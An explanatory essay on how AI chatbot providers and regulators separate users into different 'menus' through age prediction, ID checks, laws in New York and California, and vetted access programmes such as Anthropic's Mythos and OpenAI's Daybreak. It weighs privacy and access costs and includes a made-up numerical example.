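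Not all of these children claimed to be adults. As Ofcom's *Online user ages* (2022) explains, a child's false age rises along with their real one. Most platforms have a minimum age of 13, and a ten-year-old who claims to be 13 to get in will be listed as 18 when they are really 15. So the surveys show how many children could have been getting the adult menu, but they overstate how many lied to get it. They cover only social media, and I know of no similar figure for chatbots.

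Since July 2025, British law has required stronger age checks from services that allow pornography or certain other material harmful to children. In Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 5 percent of children said they had got around such checks in the past 12 months, though others may not have wanted to admit it. That figure can't be compared directly with the 22 percent, which is for false ages on profiles, but it fits the idea that fewer people make false claims when doing so takes more effort.

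### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT's users in January 2026, as it announced in *Our approach to age prediction*. According to *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account. It can treat someone as a teenager even if they gave an adult's date of birth.

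Such users may be placed in ChatGPT for Teens, a version for ages 13 to 17 that OpenAI launched in August 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, describes tighter restrictions on romantic or sexual chats and on chats about suicide and self-harm. An adult can leave this version by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age.

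Age prediction makes a false date of birth less useful, but it also turns ordinary conversation into evidence of age. Adults who don't want to show an ID might avoid subjects that could make them look young, distorting their behaviour to get a menu they were already entitled to.

The system mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report described by Keegan in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*. Those minors could have got the adult version without lying. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, in which adults were stuck in the teen version. OpenAI could let fewer minors through by treating every doubtful case as a teenager, but more adults would then have to identify themselves or accept the teen version.

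Ofcom has serious doubts about some systems that infer age from behaviour. It estimated how many children used four social media services and compared its estimates with the number of users each service treated as children. Some services' figures were consistently lower, which may mean they missed many children. Part of the gap could come from differences in counting, since Ofcom's estimates included people who weren't logged in.

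ChatGPT's menu for teenagers is not quite a subset of its menu for adults, because OpenAI shows no ads in accounts it treats as belonging to teenagers. An adult mistakenly treated as a teenager could have a reason not to correct the error if they dislike ads more than the restrictions.

### What age checks cost adults

The checks themselves are cheap. Among the services Ofcom studied, those that used outside companies paid a median of about 6 pence per check. Users completed more than 69 million checks on 32 services between July and December 2025.

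The larger drawback seems to be that some people would rather leave than prove their age. Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 pornography services fell by roughly a third after the checks began. Some of the lost visitors were presumably children, as the law intended, and the data didn't capture some people who kept visiting. But many adults also stayed away. Among former users who didn't plan to return because of concerns about proving their age, 94 percent had at least one worry about their personal data.

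They have some reason to worry. About 70,000 users of the chat service Discord may have had photos of their government IDs exposed through an outside company that handled age appeals. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI has called its ID checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but considers the compromise worthwhile.

New American rules are meant to limit the personal data users reveal when proving their age. New York will require providers to offer at least one way to verify age without a government ID and to delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). California's proposed rules would accept cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor and reveal nothing else (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). They would not accept a user's own statement of age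 alone.

### One menu for everyone

A provider can avoid checking ages by giving everybody the same menu. California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, requires providers of companion chatbots to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Most of these duties start in July 2027. The law defines companion chatbots broadly enough that Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose ones. One of the protections turns off lasting memory by default, so adults could lose a useful feature until they turned it back on.

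New York's law, signed in October, takes a similar approach. It bars twelve categories of chatbot features for minors and for anyone whose age the company hasn't checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors*, 2026).

With a single menu, nobody gains by lying about their age, but adults lose whatever the provider removes to protect children. Some providers might withdraw altogether. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected to an earlier version of the New York bill partly because students who can't afford private tutors could lose AI tools they rely on. The council has an interest in opposing the bill because it represents businesses that would have to comply, but a provider could well decide that a small group of users isn't worth the cost of checking everyone.

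This made-up example shows when each approach has the smallest total loss. Suppose 100 users qualify for the larger menu and ten don't. The larger menu is worth 5 to each user who qualifies, and providing proof is a burden of 1 for each of them. All ten unqualified users claim to qualify, and the check wrongly admits one. The table gives the total loss for different amounts of net harm per wrongly admitted user, meaning the harm minus anything that user gains.

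| Harm per wrongly admitted user | Larger menu for everyone | Checks | Smaller menu for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 105 | 500 |
| 50 | 500 | 150 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,100 | 500 |

If the harm is 5, checking people causes more loss than it prevents. If it is 50, checking clearly leads to the smallest total loss. If it is 1,000, the one person who gets past the checks does more damage than all 100 entitled users would suffer from the smaller menu. This is a good reason to have a few limits that no credential can lift, such as Anthropic's ban on helping with bioweapons attacks.

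### Vetted access to less restricted models

Anthropic's two strongest public models, released in November 2026, are a clear case of two menus. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for security teams and life scientists whom Anthropic has vetted through its verification programmes.

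Most Fable users probably lose little. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. Anthropic said that requests to an earlier version, Fable 5, fell back to a weaker model in under 5 percent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. But these losses fall mostly on people who work in security and biology, including some with legitimate projects but no approval.

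OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity is Daybreak. Applicants provide identification and information about their professional use, as OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes. Before approving an application, OpenAI also considers risk, intended use and how much the applicant could help strengthen cybersecurity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme has several tiers, so customers who further authenticate themselves as defenders can request more access. People who need only a little extra help can therefore give up less privacy.

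Purpose is harder to prove than age. A document can show that someone works for a security company, but not how they will use the model. Some people may apply honestly and misuse their access later, which no check during the application could catch. OpenAI doesn't expect its requirements to prevent all misuse.

Providers can instead penalize false claims after the fact. If a false claim is worth 5 to the person who makes it and the provider catches one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 50 to deter it. Severe penalties also worry honest users. If the provider wrongly punished one honest user in fifty, honest users would lose 1 each on average from a penalty of 50, as much as they would lose by supplying the proof in the earlier example.

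OpenAI's terms for trusted access contain a penalty of this kind. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting liabilities to third parties, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Detecting misuse also reduces privacy. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention by default for Mythos models to monitor their use, except for some security customers who already had zero-retention agreements.

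Such penalties threaten a company with money and a reputation far more than a fifteen-year-old, who has very little to lose. New York's law fines the provider instead, which gives providers a reason to check carefully, but a teenager who lies risks only getting the smaller menu.

Vetting can also exclude people it should admit. An independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them and may be unable to pay a large legal claim. If proving a legitimate purpose is as hard for this researcher as for an impostor, no required level of proof will admit the researcher and keep out the impostor.
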